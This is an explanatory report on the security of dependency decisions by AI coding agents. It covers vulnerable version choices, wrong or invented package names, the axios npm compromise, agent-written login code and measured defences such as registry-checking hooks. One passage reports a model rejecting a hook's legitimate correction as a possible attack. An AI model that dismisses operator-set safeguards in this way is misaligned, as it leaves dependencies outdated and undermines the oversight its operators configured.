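*Towards a Benchmark for Dependency Decision-Making* (Singla, Çakar and colleagues, 2026) examined 117,062 dependency changes in pull requests by agents and people. When agents added or updated a dependency, they chose a version with a publicly known security flaw 2.46% of the time, compared with 1.64% for people. In 87% of those cases for agents, a safe version was already available. The agents' flawed choices would also take more work to fix, since 37% required a new major version, which often means changing the program, compared with 13% for people.

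Overall, agents' changes removed 826 vulnerable dependencies and introduced 924, while people's changes removed 1,975 and introduced 659. This comparison probably makes agents look worse than they are. The human pull requests contained about ten dependency changes each and the agents' fewer than two, so people were probably doing more routine updates, which remove old flaws. Singla and colleagues acknowledge that the two groups may have had different tasks. The difference between 2.46% and 1.64% is less affected by this problem, but it could still reflect the kinds of projects agents work on.

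Abandoned packages are harder to detect because they may have no reported flaws. In *Slopsquatting*, Schipper (2026) gives the example of a model that recommends the Python package tabula for extracting tables from PDF files. The right package is tabula-py. The one called tabula formats plain text tables and had its last release in 2012. Schipper also checked four names that researchers had given as examples of invented packages, and all four existed on PyPI. Checking that a package exists is therefore not enough to show that it is maintained or does the intended job.

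### One flaw in many programs

A real, current and well-maintained package can still expose many programs to attack at once. On 31 March 2026, an attacker took over the npm account of the main developer of axios, a JavaScript library for sending web requests, and published two versions that gave the attacker remote access to any computer that installed them. Axios has about 83 million downloads a week, according to *The Security Decisions Claude Code and Codex Make* (Ong and Vikati, 2026).

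The attack spread through ordinary updates. Many projects accept any new release within a set range of version numbers, so their next installation can fetch a malicious version without anyone choosing it. An agent that added axios while the malicious version was available could also have installed it. But Ong and Vikati present no evidence that agents helped cause or spread the attack. The attacker took over a person's account, and axios was popular before coding agents existed.

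If agents steer more projects to the same library, an attack on that library can do more damage. Suppose 100 programs each need a library, and every library has a 1% chance of a serious flaw each year. If all 100 programs share one library, they all fail together in 1% of years. If they are spread evenly over ten libraries, at least one library fails in nearly 10% of years, but usually only ten programs are affected. Both arrangements average one affected program a year, but sharing one library makes failures rarer and larger. A widely shared library may also attract more attackers, because compromising it affects more programs.

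The same reasoning applies to hosted services. When Claude Code and Codex designed a system that needed an AI judge, each nearly always chose a model from the company that made it. An outage at that company could therefore stop both the systems and the agent a programmer would use to repair them.

Some shared risks don't depend on which library an agent picks. *npm Trusted Publishing flaw left 1,500 packages open to attackers* (Adebayo, 2026) describes a flaw in the registry's own publishing system that exposed packages with a combined 10 million downloads. A project that avoided popular libraries but still used npm could have been just as exposed.

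The axios attack also partly supports the argument that popular software is safer because more people find and fix its flaws. The security company Socket flagged the malicious versions within six minutes, whereas PhantomRaven's obscure packages were online for about two months before Koi Security reported them. Still, people and automated systems download axios about 49,000 times in an average six minutes, though many of those downloads would be of older, safe versions. Flagging a package also doesn't remove it from the registry.

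A library's popularity may reduce each user's risk while making the worst case bigger. A developer choosing a library for one program can reasonably prefer a popular one. The worst case matters more to a government or an insurer, which has to worry about thousands of programs failing on the same day.

Udinmwen (2026) reports in *Amazon warns AI is giving North Korean hackers a dangerous advantage* that Amazon blames a North Korean group for a surge in attacks on open-source packages. The attackers use AI to help disguise malware, and Udinmwen doesn't blame coding agents for choosing the packages.

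### Login and access code that agents write themselves

An agent can avoid some of these risks by writing a feature itself, as newer Claude models increasingly do. It then takes on work that a library's maintainers would have done, such as handling malformed input and fixing flaws people discover later.

Ong and Vikati tested the security of agents' code by having Claude Code with Opus 4.6 and Codex with GPT-5.4 build the same web application. They gave each agent six requests in order, covering logins, file uploads, search, administrator controls, signed messages from another service and preparation for public use. The requests described the features but didn't name libraries or security methods. Each agent built the application three times with FastAPI, a Python web framework, and three times with Next.js, for 12 sessions in total.

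The researchers then attacked or misused each application in 33 scripted tests with fixed pass conditions. Twenty-five tests checked for protections specified in the requests, such as refusing to show one user's records to another. The other eight checked for protections a careful developer might add without being asked.

| Tests passed | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Requested security, FastAPI | 96% | 92% |
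| Requested security, Next.js | 60–92% | 56–88% |
| Extra protections, both toolkits | 41.7% | 39.6% |

The toolkit affected security more than the agent did. Ong and Vikati attribute about half of the gap between FastAPI and Next.js to six tests where FastAPI's standard components handle security automatically. With Next.js, the agents had to write more of that code themselves, and their results varied widely between runs. In two of its three Next.js sessions, Claude Code's upload page accepted .exe program files, although the request allowed only two kinds of data file. The comparison between the toolkits is the study's best evidence that ready-made components make agents' code safer.

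Neither agent added much protection without being asked. None of the 12 applications limited repeated login attempts, and only three rejected weak passwords. An agent that installed a hosted login service might have got these protections without adding them itself, but the experiment didn't include such an agent.

The agents differed most in how they handled passwords and login tokens, the signed data that proves a user has logged in. Claude Code used an established library for both in all six of its sessions. Codex protected passwords with functions built into the programming language, which Ong and Vikati consider sound. In two of its six sessions, it also wrote its own token code. The Python version compared signatures in a way that could in theory leak information through timing, and it didn't check which signing method a token specified.

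Codex's FastAPI session with hand-written tokens passed 92% of the tests for requested security, the same as the two sessions that used a library. But the tests didn't cover timing attacks, so they couldn't have caught one of the flaws the researchers found by reading the code. Automated scanners also found nothing in any session. A scanner can recognise a library version with a published flaw, but a program's private login code has no version number or public list of flaws to check.

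An agent that writes the same mistake into thousands of programs could create a serious problem. The maintainers of a library can publish one fix for everybody, but each owner of custom code has to find and repair the mistake separately. The experiment does not show that this has happened.

The experiment ran three sessions for each combination of agent and toolkit, which is too few to rank Claude Code and Codex. Codex wrote more of its own security code and scored about as well as Claude Code, so the result doesn't clearly favour Amplifying's customers, who would benefit if home-made code looked risky.

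### Defences that researchers have measured

The clearest results come from YUL, the tool that Sharma and colleagues built for their study. It uses a hook, a program that the harness runs before the agent acts. When the agent tries to add a dependency, YUL looks up the package in the live registry. If the package doesn't exist or the version is out of date, YUL blocks the change and returns instructions for fixing it, and the agent tries again.

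With YUL installed, Claude Code ended up with the latest release in 39 of the 42 runs where it had first written an old version (93%). OpenCode did so in 52 of 54 (96%). Two of the five failures came from unusual declarations that YUL couldn't read, and one from a deliberate choice of an older version.

In the other two, DeepSeek's model rejected the correction. The newer version numbers weren't in its training data, and in one run it reasoned that version 7 of a tool didn't exist and that the message might be an attack. Opus accepted the same kind of correction, probably because Claude Code's system prompt includes an instruction to treat messages from hooks as coming from the user. OpenCode has no such instruction, so whether a safeguard works can depend on the harness.

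The newest version is not always the safest. If an agent had added axios while a malicious version was the latest release, YUL's rule would have steered it towards that version. Some developers wait several days before accepting a new release, which gives others time to detect an attack. Sharma and colleagues object that waiting also leaves known flaws in place longer. A check could skip the wait when the current version has a known flaw, but they didn't test one.

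A lockfile records the exact version of each dependency, so a later installation doesn't silently fetch a new one. It would have protected an existing project from the malicious axios releases, but it also preserves old flaws until somebody updates the file. Automated update tools can help. Sharma and colleagues cite research in which projects that used them upgraded 1.6 times as often as projects that didn't. In Ong and Vikati's tests, neither agent locked its dependency versions.

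Several tools check for invented package names before the code reaches the user. *Names Can Hurt* (2026) describes an agent that re-prompts its model when a package looks invented, then switches to another model if that fails. *PackMonitor* (2026) checks names while the model is still generating them. Both could prevent failed installations, but a registry lookup can't detect an invented name that an attacker has already registered.

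Giving a model registry information before it answers is less reliable than a block. Djire and colleagues tried this with eight small open models in four programming languages, and it reduced the rate of invented packages in only 18 of the 32 model-language pairs. When the prompts contained fake package names, the rate rose by as much as 45 percentage points, although registry information still helped more than changes to how the model chose its words. The results may not apply to large models, which invent fewer packages.

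A company can also check more than a package's existence and age. Bagmar and Saraf's hook blocks packages that are misspelled, untrusted or known to be vulnerable, and it stopped 10 of 11 test attacks, according to Sharma and colleagues. The hook checks only installation commands, so it would miss a version that an agent writes directly into a file, as both agents did with GitHub Actions.

Approved-package lists are stricter because they allow only software that somebody has already reviewed. The evidence that they work is indirect and mostly comes from VIBench, where models almost never picked their provider's service when the list in the prompt left it out. Singla and colleagues have proposed a benchmark to test whether agents obey such lists and still finish the work, but it was only a plan as of January 2026.

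A list of approved packages would also have to specify versions, because the malicious axios releases were published under the legitimate package's name. Such a list moves some of the gatekeeping from the agent to whoever maintains it. A new supplier would have to persuade that person before the agent could pick its product, however good the documentation was.
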